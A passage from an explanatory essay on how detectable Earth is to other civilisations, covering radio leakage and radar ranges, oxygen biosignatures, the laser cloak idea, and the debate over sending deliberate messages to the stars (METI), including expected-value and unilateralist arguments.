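Their strongest example is the radar at Arecibo, which bounced signals off planets and asteroids. They give it an EIRP of 20 terawatts, or 20 trillion watts. The listener has a copy of SKA-Mid, a radio array under construction in South Africa that will include the MeerKAT dishes, with an SEFD of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶ watts per square metre per hertz. It listens for an hour in a channel 0.01 hertz wide and insists on a ratio of 5. Then √(τ/Δν) is √(3,600/0.01) = 600, and

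d = √[ 2 × 10¹³ / (4π × 5 × 1.5 × 10⁻²⁶) × 600 ] ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰ metres

or about 12,000 light years. Darling's lower figure of 3 trillion watts for the 1974 message would shorten this range by about 60%.

The range grows with the square root of the collecting area. *Opportunity Lost in Searching for Technosignatures* (Prabu, DeBoer and colleagues, 2026) gives areas of 3,000 square metres for the Parkes dish in Australia and 32,000 for the full SKA-Mid. The table applies the formula to these and to two larger telescopes, assuming equally quiet receivers.

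| Collecting area | Could detect the radar's steady tone from | Could read ten bits a second from |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m² (Parkes) | 3,700 light years | 47 light years |
| 32,000 m² (SKA-Mid) | 12,000 light years | 150 light years |
| 1 km² | 67,000 light years | 860 light years |
| 100 km² | 670,000 light years | 8,600 light years |

Reading a message is much harder than detecting a signal, because a listener can average a steady tone for an hour but has only a tenth of a second for each bit. Reading also requires a channel about 10 hertz wide. Someone in the star cluster M13 would need a telescope with an area of about 800 square kilometres to read the Arecibo message.

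The signal will be detectable at these distances once it reaches them, but Arecibo's powerful radar dates from the 1970s, so its earliest signals have travelled only about 50 light years.

### What instruments like ours would find

Sheikh and colleagues asked from how far away a copy of humanity's instruments could detect each sign of our technology. They included a few instruments that don't exist yet, such as SKA-Mid and the Habitable Worlds Observatory, a space telescope that NASA is planning.

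| Sign of technology | Instrument and observing time | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | SKA-Mid, 1 hour | 12,000 light years |
| Radio commands to distant spacecraft | SKA-Mid, 1 hour | 65 light years |
| Laser signals to spacecraft | Keck II telescope in Hawaii, 10 hours | 5.9 light years |
| Nitrogen dioxide from burning fuel | Habitable Worlds Observatory, 300 hours | 5.7 light years |
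| Mobile phone networks | SKA-Mid, 1 hour | 4.0 light years |
| City lights | 6-metre space telescope, 300 hours | 0.036 light years |
| Warmth of a large city | James Webb Space Telescope, 3 hours | 30 times the Earth–Sun distance |
| Lander on the Moon | Camera of a lunar orbiter | 8,600 km |

The nearest star is 4.2 light years away, so only the first four would be detectable from another star. The nitrogen dioxide figure is generous because it assumes a cloudless Earth and 1980 pollution levels, which were two to three times higher than today's.

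The order of the list is more reliable than some of its numbers. Mobile phone signals can be 20 megahertz wide, which reduces the formula's result from 4.0 light years to 0.8, although Sheikh and colleagues think they probably underestimated the power. The figure for spacecraft commands assumes an EIRP of 965 million watts. In *Detecting Extraterrestrial Civilizations That Employ an Earth-level Deep Space Network*, Fan, Wright and Lazio (2025) describe a typical transmission of 20 kilowatts from a 70-metre dish, which gives an EIRP of about 420 billion watts. But they spread the signal over a kilohertz, which makes it harder to detect. They find that the Green Bank Telescope, a 100-metre dish in West Virginia, could detect it from about 23 light years away. SKA-Mid could detect the same signal from almost 100 light years away with an hour of observation.

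### Steady leakage

Leakage is radio emission that escapes into space as a by-product of other uses. Garrett (2026) explains in *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* that fifty years ago most of it came from a fairly small number of powerful television and radio stations, each with a narrow signal. Now much of it comes from vast numbers of phones, masts and Wi-Fi devices, which are weak and spread their power over wide bands. According to *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'*, the Parkes telescope could not have detected even the old television signals from Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system.

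Garrett puts the Earth's combined leakage at about 400 watts per hertz at frequencies of one to two gigahertz. In 1,000 hours, a worldwide network of telescopes that included the full SKA could detect a civilisation about 330 light years away that leaked a thousand times as much. By the square-root rule, the same network could detect the Earth from about 10 light years away. Roughly ten star systems lie within that distance.

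The Earth's radio leakage is faint compared with what our own searches can detect. In *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, Croft (2026) looked for broadband emission in nine years of images from a large American radio array. Natural sources and chance could explain everything found. For a typical star, the search ruled out only steady transmitters about a million times stronger than the Earth's leakage. A search that sensitive could not detect the Earth from more than about a quarter of a light year away.

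Airport radar may be detectable from much farther away. In July 2025, Ramiro Caisse Saide and Garrett presented simulations of how the world's radars would look from six nearby stars as the Earth turns. The Royal Astronomical Society's *How airports like Heathrow and Gatwick could help aliens spot Earth* reports that civilian airport radars emit a combined 2 × 10¹⁵ watts, which a telescope like Green Bank could detect from 200 light years away. Military radars add a peak of about 10¹⁴ watts in sweeping beams that look up to a hundred times stronger from some positions than from others.

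The airport figure is a hundred times Arecibo's EIRP, but the detection range is sixty times shorter, which is reasonable if the power is spread over several megahertz. The airport figure is harder to reconcile with Garrett's later estimate of 400 watts per hertz, which also draws on simulations of radar. Even over a full gigahertz, that estimate gives only 400 billion watts, 5,000 times less. The larger figure may be for beams at their brightest, and the smaller one an average over time and direction. The 2025 results were preliminary, and in May 2026 Garrett still listed the full paper as in preparation. For now, the range of our steady leakage could be anything from about 10 to 200 light years.

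### Narrow beams

Earth's strongest signals are radar beams, which are also the least likely to reach anyone because they are narrow. *The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space* (2012) contrasts television leakage, which spreads in a sphere, with radar beams, which stick out from the planet "like pins on a pincushion".

Fan and colleagues used twenty years of schedules from NASA's Deep Space Network, the dishes in California, Spain and Australia that communicate with distant spacecraft, to work out the direction of each transmission. Because the spacecraft mostly travel close to the plane of the Earth's orbit, 79% of the transmitting time went to the strip of sky within 5 degrees of that plane. The most common target was Mars. At any given moment, there was a 77% chance that the network was transmitting to within 2 arcminutes (a thirtieth of a degree) of the planet, 400,000 times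 the average for the whole sky. The beams are much wider than Mars appears from Earth, so most of the power misses the planet and continues into space.

An observer who looked when the Earth and Mars lined up would therefore probably be in a beam. But Mars moves very roughly half a degree a day across our sky, so it stays that close to any one star for only a few hours, and it never passes in front of most stars. Of the 128 star systems within 23 light years, about eleven should lie in the favoured strip.

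Arecibo's radar was even more selective. *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging'* says the radar sent a steady tone, the easiest signal to detect, for only about an hour a year, while operators were setting up. It also says the beam covered a hundred-thousandth of the sky and had a 2% chance of containing one of the 2,000 roughly Sun-like stars within 100 light years, but that chance is too high. To make a million watts look like 20 trillion, the dish has to concentrate them into about one twenty-millionth of the sky, which reduces the chance to 0.01%. If the radar pointed in a random direction for an hour each year, its beam would reach a given star about once every 20 million years.

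A deliberate message removes this element of luck. Zaitsev's Cosmic Call 1 transmitted to each of its four target stars for about four hours. A sender could also target the same star every week. A beam that passes only once is as hard to confirm as the "Wow!" signal, but repeated transmissions would let the recipient check the signal, point a larger telescope at us and work out that the source orbits the Sun.

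### Oxygen

Signs of life on Earth have been detectable from space for much longer than signs of technology. Plants and microbes release oxygen, most of which would react with rocks and other gases and disappear from the air if nothing replaced it. Oxygen began to build up more than two billion years ago and has been plentiful for hundreds of millions of years. Light carrying evidence of it has long since reached every star in the Milky Way and many other galaxies.

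Earth's radio signals have been travelling for little more than a century, so the farthest have gone just over 100 light years. If star systems are as common farther out as they are within 23 light years, there are about 11,000 within 100 light years, roughly one in ten million of the stars in our galaxy.

An observer could detect the oxygen in two ways. With a very large telescope, they could separate the Earth's light from the Sun's and look for the colours that oxygen absorbs, which is possible from any direction. They could also wait for a transit, when the Earth passes in front of the Sun and a little sunlight shines through our atmosphere, but transits are visible from only about one star in 200.

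SETI researchers have taken an interest in these stars because anyone there has an extra way to find us and perhaps a reason to signal. *The Breakthrough Listen Search for Intelligent Life* (2020) reports a search of twenty of them, between 23 and 470 light years away. The search found no artificial signals, although it could have detected a transmitter with 0.1% of the power of Arecibo's radar at the nearest star, or 88% at the farthest.

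### What "they already know we are here" establishes

Any civilisation in the galaxy with a good enough telescope could have learned long ago, from the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere, that the planet is probably inhabited. It could not be certain, because chemistry without life can also produce oxygen, and it could not tell from the oxygen whether the inhabitants build radios.

Our radio signals could have revealed our technology only within about 100 light years of Earth. Even there, someone would have needed a telescope at least as good as our best, pointed at Earth at the right time, to detect them.

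Only civilisations within about 50 light years, a region with some 1,300 star systems, could have heard our first century of radio and responded by now, because the signal and the response both take time to travel. This undermines an argument made by some supporters of METI, described in *Policy options for the radio detectability of Earth* (Haqq-Misra, 2018), that any harm aliens could do us should already have happened because they must have detected us by now.

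Haqq-Misra writes the value of sending a message as

U = p × M − C

where p is the chance that somebody detects it, M is the value of what they do next (negative if they harm us) and C is the cost of transmitting. If they might have detected us anyway, the message is responsible only for the increase in that chance. Let p₀ be the chance without the message and p₁ the chance with it. Then

U = (p₁ − p₀) × M − C

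Let p₀ be the probability that a civilisation notices us without a message, and p₁ the probability that it notices us if we send one. If it already knew about us, p₀ would be 1, and a message would add neither the danger nor the benefit of being discovered. For a star 20 light years away, p₀ might be 1% and p₁ 50%, so the message would account for nearly all the risk. Nobody knows the real values, but our beams are narrow, which suggests that p₀ is small for most stars unless their inhabitants have much better telescopes than ours. This comparison also assumes that being noticed by accident and being addressed have the same consequences. Recipients of a message would learn that we want contact, and perhaps a good deal else about us that they could not learn from an airport radar.

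### The laser cloak

Hiding the Earth would mean dealing with its light as well as its radio signals. Kipping and Teachey (2016), in *A Cloaking Device for Transiting Planets*, worked out how to hide the Earth from astronomers who look for transits, the method that had found most known planets in the decade before they wrote. When the Earth crosses the Sun, it blocks about 0.008% of the sunlight for up to 13 hours, once a year. During the transit, a laser on the night side of the Earth could shine at the observer's star, brightening and fading to fill in the dip exactly. The observer's telescope could not separate the laser from the Sun, and would record a star of constant brightness.

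The laser needs surprisingly little power because its beam is aimed at one place instead of spreading in every direction like sunlight. The beam from a laser array 10 metres across is still narrower than the distance from the Earth to the Sun after 33 light years. The power required is the same for near and distant stars, since the laser and the sunlight weaken at the same rate with distance.

| What the laser hides | Which observer it would deceive | Peak power |
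|---|---|---|
| The dip, using one colour of light | One who measures total brightness, as NASA's Kepler telescope did | 30 megawatts |
| The dip at every wavelength | One who splits the light into its colours | 250 megawatts |
| Only the marks of oxygen and ozone | One who looks for signs of life during a transit | 160 kilowatts |

The first version would run for about 10 hours a year for each star. The second would need some 6,000 lasers of slightly different colours to hide the planet from an instrument as good as the main spectrograph on the James Webb telescope. The third would leave the planet visible but make it look lifeless. With about a megawatt of power, the lasers could hide the whole atmosphere, making the Earth look like bare rock.

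Each beam covers only one star. Observers in about 50 star systems within 100 light years could see the Earth cross the Sun, on a different date in each system. One set of lasers could therefore hide the transit from nearly all of them in turn, at about one system a week, although it would need to be in space or spread over several sites on the ground to keep every target in view. Within 1,000 light years there would be roughly 50,000 such systems, with about 60 transits in progress at any moment, so we would need about 60 sets.

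Aiming the beam is more difficult. For nearby stars the beam is narrower than the observer's planetary system, so we would have to know where the observer's planet was, and even then the telescope might be somewhere else. Kipping and Teachey suggest widening the beam, which takes more power.

The cloak also works only against transits. Astronomers elsewhere could still find the Earth from the slight wobble its gravity causes in the Sun. They could also detect its oxygen by photographing the planet directly, and if they had watched a transit that showed no oxygen, they would know that something was wrong. A laser of a single colour would stand out to anyone who split the light into a spectrum. In each case, observers who might otherwise have seen only a living planet would have evidence of a civilisation that has lasers and is trying to hide.

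Kipping and Teachey conclude that the lasers may be more useful for attracting attention than for hiding. Cancelling only the beginning and end of a transit would give the dip in starlight a shape that no natural object could produce, and would take about a hundredth of the energy needed to hide the whole transit.

### Reducing our leakage

Haqq-Misra describes three policies on Earth's visibility. "Precautionary malevolence" assumes that contact would be harmful, so people should not transmit. An extreme version would also hide city lights and pollution. "Assumed benevolence" favours sending messages, which would make Earth more visible from the stars they are sent to. "Preliminary neutrality" lets people listen and transmit as they like until someone detects an alien civilisation, when all transmissions would stop for a worldwide discussion. Under this policy, Earth would remain about as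 visible as it is now.

He argues that only detecting aliens could tell us whether contact would be good or bad, so we have to choose by assumption. To prove this, he restates the question as Turing's unsolvable problem of whether a computer program will ever finish. The proof fails because many easy questions can be restated in the same way. We may well lack the evidence to choose, but that depends on what astronomers can observe, not on a mathematical limit.

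He also cites Shostak's view that hiding our leakage would be prohibitively burdensome. It would mean redesigning or switching off phone networks, airport radar and the dishes that control spacecraft. The radar that tracks asteroids is a harder case. It is our most visible transmitter, and few people would notice if it were switched off. But although telescopes find most asteroids, radar measures their distance and speed so precisely that astronomers can predict their paths much further ahead. Without it, we might have less warning of an impact.

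Operators could avoid most of this loss by checking a star catalogue before transmitting and, if a nearby star lay behind the asteroid, waiting until the asteroid had moved. With a beam as narrow as Arecibo's, they would rarely have to wait. This precaution would not protect us from listeners thousands of light years away, since a beam passes over more stars the farther it goes, but those listeners could not respond for thousands of years.

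Some leakage may decline even without a policy to reduce it. Space agencies are testing lasers for communicating with spacecraft, and Fan and colleagues give the example of a beam 0.2 arcseconds wide, nearly 700 times narrower than the tightest beam in the Deep Space Network. A planet behind the spacecraft could block such a beam completely.

Satellites are a growing source of radio emission. Prabu and colleagues estimated from public orbital records that the share of a radio telescope's view occupied by satellites roughly doubled between 2008 and 2025. Satellite signals can look like the ones SETI is looking for, so quieter satellites would help that search even if no other civilisation is trying to detect Earth.

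### Which observers hiding could defeat

If every transmitter on Earth stopped in 2026, a century of radio signals would still travel outwards in a shell about 100 light years thick. A listener 1,000 light years away could detect us only between about 2926 and 3026. If it checked each star once every thousand years, it would have about a one in ten chance of looking at the right time. If we kept transmitting for ten thousand years, it would look about ten times while our signals were passing. Radio silence would therefore make distant listeners who search rarely much less likely to detect us, provided that people kept it up.

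| Observer | What hiding could do |
|---|---|
| Radio listener more than 100 light years away | Shorten the time in which it could find us to about a century |
| Radio listener within 100 light years | Help only if it has not yet noticed us |
| Astronomer who finds planets by transits | Deceive it from now on, if we know where it is and never miss a transit |
| Astronomer who can photograph the Earth | Remove the signs of technology at great cost, but not the oxygen |
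| Probe already in the Solar System | Nothing |
| Machines that visit every star | Nothing |

Hiding works best against observers whose instruments are about as good as ours. These observers are also the least likely to be able to reach and harm us. A civilisation that could build a relativistic weapon could probably also build a telescope large enough to detect the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere.

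## The 2015 call to halt deliberate transmissions, and the arguments on both sides

Refraining from sending messages would take no work, unlike hiding the Earth, which would take constant effort. In February 2015 a group of scientists and writers asked people not to send any, at least until the world had discussed the matter.

### What happened in 2015

The dispute became acute when Vakoch and Shostak, both then at the SETI Institute, proposed using Arecibo to send powerful messages to the nearest stars. John Gertz, a businessman and former chairman of the institute's board, recalls in *Reviewing METI* (2016) that the board rejected the proposal. He became one of METI's strongest critics.

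Both sides argued their case at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in San Jose, California, in mid-February. According to Associations Now (2015), the association took no side and wanted only to host the discussion. The Space Review's *Who speaks for Earth, and does it really matter* describes a press conference the day before the debate. There, Vakoch suggested that Arecibo could send messages to stars within about 80 light years, perhaps during its radar sessions. Brin replied that the whole world should discuss any such project first.

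Just before the debate, the opponents published a statement drafted by members of Berkeley's SETI programme. They wrote that nobody can predict whether an alien civilisation would be "benign or hostile". They asked for a "worldwide scientific, political and humanitarian discussion" before anyone sent a message, and wanted the decision to rest on a worldwide consensus. The signatories included Brin, Michaud, Werthimer, the physicists Paul Davies and James Benford, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the best-known opponent of contact, did not sign.

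The statement did not ask for a permanent ban. According to *Reworking the SETI Paradox* (2020), Gertz goes further and wants governments to prohibit any deliberate signal to another star that is stronger than a television broadcast.

Vakoch founded METI International that July. He later told Inside Outer Space that sending "intentional, powerful signals" was one of its top priorities. Also in July, the organisation behind Breakthrough Listen announced a competition to design a message, with prizes worth $1 million, and promised not to transmit anything until there had been a wide-ranging debate.

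### The case for sending, and the replies

Zaitsev argues in *Sending and Searching for Interstellar Messages* (2007) that searching makes sense only if somebody is sending. If every civilisation decides that listening is safer, none will hear anything. People who support SETI but oppose METI are therefore relying on others to take a risk they refuse to take themselves, a position known as the SETI paradox. Zaitsev also sees a message as a gift that would tell other civilisations "You are not alone!"

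Gertz asks why the youngest civilisation should start the conversation. Brin, in *The Search For Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, adds that an old civilisation could easily send a short greeting, or "ping", to each promising planet once a year or once a century. If powerful civilisations exist and don't do this, perhaps they know of a danger that we don't.

The paradox also requires nearly every civilisation to make the same choice. If there were 100 civilisations and each had an independent 5% chance of deciding to transmit, the chance that all of them would stay silent would be 0.6%. Silence among many civilisations would therefore need a common cause, which could be a shared danger. But nobody has shown that they are all silent. Brin himself complains that today's telescopes examine small patches of sky for short periods and would probably miss a brief signal. Sixty years of searching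 has produced evidence against loud, permanent beacons but hardly any against occasional greetings.

Zaitsev answered that the silent civilisations may be timid. He proposed adding a factor to the Drake equation for the share of civilisations with the courage to transmit. This is possible, but it would mean that civilisations far more powerful than ours are afraid of something we can safely ignore.

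Vakoch has a better argument for going first. In *The Importance of Active SETI*, part of a 2014 debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound, he argues that any civilisation we contact is almost certainly much older than ours and has probably dealt with other newcomers. It should therefore be better at deciphering our message than we would be at deciphering theirs. If so, the younger civilisation should send the first message.

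In his reply, *Trust Me, I Know Exactly What’s Out There!* (Cato Unbound, 2014), Brin calls Vakoch's argument perhaps the first cogent one for METI, but rejects it. He argues that an older civilisation could send a simple signal inviting us to write, which would give us a target and some reassurance. A considerate civilisation could do this, but Vakoch's point is that we don't know whether any would. His argument still gives a reason to think that a message might be understood, but it gives no reason to think that sending one is safe.

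#### A deliberate silence

Vakoch also believes that any civilisation able to travel here would already know about us. To explain why we should still send messages, he uses the zoo hypothesis, which the astronomer John Ball proposed in 1973. Under this hypothesis, other civilisations know we exist but keep quiet to avoid interfering with our development. Vakoch suggests that their rules might require silence while they receive only our leakage, but permit a reply once we address them deliberately.

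Brin objects that people have already tried this. In 1996 Allen Tough, a Canadian professor, set up a website that invited any alien probe monitoring our computer networks to make itself known. Brin contributed thirteen messages, written for probes with different reasons for staying silent. Tough never received a reply that he could verify. This is some evidence against watchers who are close enough to read the internet and are waiting only for an invitation, but it is little evidence about watchers at another star.

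It is also hard to know what the zookeepers would be waiting for. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* mentions a METI programme, sustainable development and international unity as possibilities. If they were waiting for unity, a message sent by a small group against wide opposition would be unlikely to impress them. Brin suggests that they might want to see whether newcomers talk things over first.

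Robin Hanson generalises this objection in Cato Unbound (2014) by comparing Vakoch's argument to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that belief in God is a good bet even if God probably doesn't exist, because the reward would be so large. The standard reply is that there are many possible gods, who might reward different behaviour. Similarly, some aliens might help those who call, and others might help only those who show good sense by keeping quiet. Without evidence about which kind is more common, the size of the reward gives no reason to call.

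#### Whether old civilisations have learnt restraint

Many supporters of METI expect old civilisations to be peaceful. Like Drake in his reply to Ryle, Carl Sagan argued that warlike species destroy themselves, so those that survive long must have learnt restraint.

At most, this shows that the survivors have stopped attacking each other. Gertz gives the example of dolphins, which are highly social and mostly harmless to people, but deadly to squid. Hanson argues in Cato Unbound's *Should humanity shout to the galaxy “We are here!”* (2014) that people have become less violent partly by learning when violence benefits them. They start fewer pointless fights, but are also quicker to exploit those who cannot fight back. An old civilisation that treats its equals well might still treat us badly.

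Brin adds that even a peaceful species may be a dangerous neighbour, since rabbits are unaggressive but spread wherever they can. In Centauri Dreams' *METI* (2017), nine critics, including Brin, Gertz, Michaud and Werthimer, note that humans have not been very altruistic towards dolphins, whales or chimpanzees. The record is more mixed than they suggest, since most countries have given up commercial whaling, partly out of concern for the whales.

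In *Extraterrestrial Evolutionary Psychology*, the anthropologist Barkow tries to predict how aliens would behave from how they evolved. A species whose groups competed with each other, as ours did, would probably favour its own kind but might respond to friendliness. A species that evolved alongside a rival intelligent species might be automatically hostile to all others, and its version of SETI could be a search for enemies. Hanson replies that this might hold for aliens a thousand years ahead of us, but that after a million years their later surroundings would have shaped them far more than their origins. If he is right, we can't infer from biology whether aliens would be friendly or hostile.

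#### What contact might teach us

Supporters also hope to learn from contact. Zaitsev thought this knowledge might save humanity, and *Reworking the SETI Paradox* summarises his argument that a civilisation that never tries to make contact could die of apathy and isolation.

Hanson doubts that useful knowledge would arrive in time. If aliens are close enough to answer within a few centuries, there must be thousands of civilisations in the galaxy, and he finds it worrying that they all seem to be keeping quiet. If they are much farther away, then by the time they answer, humanity will either be extinct or have learnt most of what they could teach. An answer also could not help humanity survive any danger that comes before the answer does.

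Gertz thinks aliens might want to trade rather than attack or help. He would therefore send only a few samples, such as some Beethoven and Maxwell's equations, and keep the rest, including Einstein's equations, to bargain with. But a civilisation that can receive the message has presumably already worked out Einstein's equations, so music may be the better offer.

#### Whether METI is an experiment

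Vakoch presents METI as a scientific test. The first radio search, by Drake in 1960, covered only two stars, but for all anyone knew then, almost every star might have had a civilisation. A first series of messages could similarly test whether civilisations are common and ready to answer.

Gertz objects that an experiment needs somebody to record the result. A reply from a star 29 light years away could arrive after 58 years, or much later if the recipients took time to decode and debate the message. Someone would have to watch the star continuously for years, which takes several telescopes spaced around the world because the star sets at each site. He calculates that with four dedicated telescopes, senders could transmit about 80 messages in a century and listen properly for up to 40 replies. In 2016 he knew of no METI group that had made such arrangements. Without them, people might miss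 a friendly reply and would still be exposed to a hostile one. Senders could meet this objection by paying for the telescopes, though that would make METI much more expensive.

### The case against sending, and the replies

Nobody can take back a radio signal, and Gertz argues that those who send one impose the consequences on generations who had no say. Vakoch replies that waiting also affects future generations, because every year of delay postpones any answer by a year. Shostak adds that if even a tiny chance of disaster is unacceptable, a moratorium could never end. He told the 2015 press conference that restrictions on powerful transmitters could "hamstring every future generation".

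Brin replied that nobody had proposed a permanent ban and that one would be impossible, since he expected that within a decade or two private individuals would own lasers capable of signalling other stars. A temporary moratorium is a more moderate proposal but also a less useful one, because it only delays the danger. A reader of Centauri Dreams asked the critics to say when they would agree to transmit, and they have been vague about this. Gertz wants people to listen for decades or even centuries first. He also suggests that METI's supporters should at least wait until the mid-2030s, the end of the twenty years within which Shostak expected SETI to succeed.

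A twenty-year delay would have little downside. For a star 50 light years away, it would postpone the earliest possible reply from 2126 to 2146. In the meantime, better telescopes might show which nearby planets have oxygen or signs of technology. They could not show whether any inhabitants were friendly, so waiting would help more with choosing targets than with deciding whether to transmit at all.

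#### The lesson of Columbus

Hawking warned in 2010 that a visit from aliens would turn out "much as when Columbus landed in America" (quoted in Preposterous Universe, 2010). He thought people should do everything possible to avoid contact.

Shostak has dismissed such fears as "paranoia based on nothing more than conjecture". Even other critics of METI doubt part of Hawking's scenario. Brin considers alien raiders looking for resources far-fetched, and Gertz notes that water and minerals must be just as common around the aliens' own star. The nine critics who wrote in 2017 thought aliens would be more likely to act because they saw a new spacefaring civilisation as a threat than because they wanted resources. This fear is also behind the dark forest argument.

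The comparison with Columbus is weak in several ways. Europeans and Native Americans belonged to one species, so they wanted the same land and could catch the same diseases. The Europeans could also cross the ocean in weeks. The comparison still holds in that the weaker side could neither predict nor control what the stronger side would do. This supports caution but doesn't establish how likely a disaster is.

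#### Who may decide

The critics all object that no small group should make this decision for everyone. Gertz points out that medical researchers need an ethics board's approval before they experiment on people, whereas astronomers, who normally only observe, have no such system. Centauri Dreams' *Freelancing an Interstellar Message* (2016) compares discussion before a transmission to an environmental impact statement. As a model, critics most often mention the 1970s conferences at Asilomar, California, where biologists agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering and then continued their research.

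Vakoch agrees that anyone planning to transmit should encourage international discussion, but he doesn't think they should need permission from a body such as the United Nations. He doubts that governments would debate messages to aliens before there is evidence that aliens exist. His doubt is supported by the United Nations' response to a proposal for a decision process in 2000, which it merely filed. He therefore wants the senders to organise the discussion, and gives as examples a SETI Institute workshop with speakers from six countries and a website to which people from more than seventy countries have submitted messages. But both were about the content of messages, and the critics want to discuss whether to send any.

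Vakoch also argues that SETI cannot avoid the problem. He told NASA Watch that if astronomers detected a signal, there would be "no way to prevent a cacophony of responses from Earth". This is a good reason to agree on rules before a detection, but a weaker defence of transmitting now, because after a detection people would at least know where the other civilisation was and that it felt safe enough to transmit.

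Hanson thinks controlling METI is practical because far fewer people can send a powerful message to the stars than can emit carbon dioxide. Governments have been slow to reduce emissions, so the comparison is only mildly encouraging, but a rule for METI would need the cooperation of a few dozen observatories and space agencies rather than whole economies.

### Attempts to weigh the benefits and harms

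Gertz invites readers to compare the eminence of the two sides, and his list of METI's opponents is impressive. But at the 2015 press conference, Brin described SETI as "the only really important scientific field without any subject matter". If he is right, nobody on either side is an expert on aliens, so neither side can win the argument by listing eminent supporters. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) observes that people's attitudes to METI generally reflect their existing beliefs about whether aliens would help or harm us.

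*Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?*, by Seth Baum, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Shawn Domagal-Goldman, is the broadest attempt to get beyond such beliefs. They sort contact scenarios by whether the result would be good, neutral or bad for humanity, and divide the bad ones into intentional and unintentional harm. Bad outcomes make up a large part of the list, but they warn that this doesn't make them likely, since there may just be more ways for contact to go wrong. They give no probabilities. They criticise writers who assume the one scenario that matches their own hopes or fears, and the list is useful mainly for correcting that habit.

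*The Benefits and Harms of Transmitting Into Space*, by Haqq-Misra, Baum and two others, separates ordinary radio use from deliberate messages. They conclude that the benefits of using radio on Earth probably outweigh the danger of detection. They don't conclude this about large, long-lasting METI programmes, because nobody knows whether contact would be good or bad. The distinction is sensible, since radio has large, observable benefits, while all the benefits of METI depend on who answers.

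### Caballero's estimate from human invasions

Caballero (2022), in *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations*, tries to estimate the probability that aliens would invade us. He asks how likely humanity would be to invade an inhabited planet, and assumes that aliens would be equally likely to do so.

The calculation has four steps:

1. He counts the invasions that each country started between 1915 and 2022. For each country, he multiplies its share of all these invasions by its share of the world's military spending. He adds up the products and divides by 195, the number of countries. The result is 0.026%, which he raises to 0.028% as an upper limit.
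2. Over about fifty years, the frequency of invasions fell by 1.15% a year while energy use grew by 2.24% a year. At that rate, humanity would use 10¹⁶ watts in about 260 years, which he takes as the level at which a civilisation can travel to nearby stars. If invasions continue to decline until then, the 0.028% falls to 0.0014%.
3. He multiplies this by 15,785, a high estimate of the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and gets 0.22 hostile civilisations.
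4. He spreads these over 40 billion habitable planets to find the chance that a message reaches a hostile one.

He puts that chance at 5.52 × 10⁻⁸ per cent, or about 1 in 1.8 billion. He compares it with the 1 in 100 million yearly chance of an asteroid impact like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and concludes that we could send 18 messages before the two risks were equal.

The last step contains an arithmetic error. Dividing 0.22 by 40 billion gives about 1 in 180 billion, so by his own figures we could send about 1,800 messages. He also compares a risk per message with a risk per year.

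The first step is a more serious problem, because its result measures how far invasions and military spending are concentrated in the same countries, not the probability of an invasion. If every country had started ten times as many invasions, each country's share of the total would be the same, and so would the 0.026%. The United States alone, with 14 of the 158 invasions and 38% of the spending, accounts for about two thirds of that figure.

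Even a correct figure for humans would be weak evidence about aliens. Pollsters who question a thousand people can use the variation in the answers to estimate how far the average might be from the truth, but a sample of one species doesn't show how much species vary. The 195 countries cannot stand in for 195 species, because they share the same biology, planet and history. Trade, international law and fear of retaliation may also explain much of the decline in invasions, and none of these would restrain a civilisation facing a target that could not fight back.

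A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how little one case can establish. Suppose that at the start we consider every possible share of peaceful civilisations equally likely. If we then observe n civilisations and s of them are peaceful, the chance that the next one is peaceful is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If humanity met another civilisation and behaved perfectly, that single observation would imply a two in three chance that the next species would also behave well, and a one in three chance that it would be hostile. Humanity has never met another civilisation, so we lack even that observation.

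Caballero's estimate could be far too high or far too low. His claim that a message to a single star will probably reach nobody still holds, because it follows from the number of stars and requires no assumptions about human wars.

### What expected value can say

Hanson's proposal in Cato Unbound needs fewer numbers. Let G be the value of what friendly aliens would give us and L the loss if hostile ones destroyed us. If a message itself costs almost nothing, sending it has a positive expected value only if

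P(help) / P(destruction) > L / G

Hanson guesses that L is at least a thousand times G, and that a message is less than a hundred times as likely to bring help as destruction. If he is right, the expected loss from sending exceeds the expected gain. The number of civilisations doesn't affect this comparison, because a message that reaches nobody brings neither help nor harm.

A supporter could change the answer by changing either guess. If Zaitsev is right that contact could save a civilisation, which the calculation cannot determine, G might be much larger. For instance, if friendly aliens would raise our chance of long-term survival by ten percentage points, G would be about a tenth of the value of survival. L would then be ten times G, and a chance ratio just under 100 would make sending a good bet.

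Brin said in Centauri Dreams (2013) that nobody knows the odds of a bad outcome "within many orders of magnitude". Such uncertainty favours caution more than it may seem. Suppose that a message has a one-in-a-million chance of bringing help, and that its chance of bringing destruction is one in a trillion on an optimistic theory and one in 100 million on a pessimistic one. With Hanson's ratio of a thousand, sending is a good bet on the first theory and a bad one on the second. Someone unsure which to believe should average the two, and the pessimistic theory dominates the average. Giving it a weight of just over 10% makes sending a bad bet.

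The same reasoning can favour transmitting if the benefits are uncertain, because a small chance that contact would rescue humanity from extinction could dominate the average. The calculation therefore shows which beliefs matter most, but it gives an answer only to someone who already has fairly definite views about them.

Hanson also uses spending to estimate how much risk people should accept from radar. Arecibo's radar cost about $10 million a year and transmitted about 2% of the time, so the world spent roughly two billionths of its income on transmitting. Assuming the benefits were about as large as the cost, he argues, using the radar indefinitely was a bad deal if it raised the chance that aliens would destroy us by even one in a billion.

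This threshold probably undervalues radar that tracks asteroids. If the radar reduced the one-in-100-million yearly risk of an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs by one part in a thousand, a century of use would prevent as much risk as Hanson's threshold allows. Sending messages to other civilisations has no comparable benefit that we can count on.

### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most people judged the risk correctly, somebody might still transmit. Hanson points out that when opinions differ and anyone is free to send, the most optimistic are the most likely to do so. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone is well-meaning and careful, because careful people still make occasional mistakes.

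Suppose that transmitting is in fact too dangerous, and that each of n groups has an independent chance e of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one group sends is

P = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

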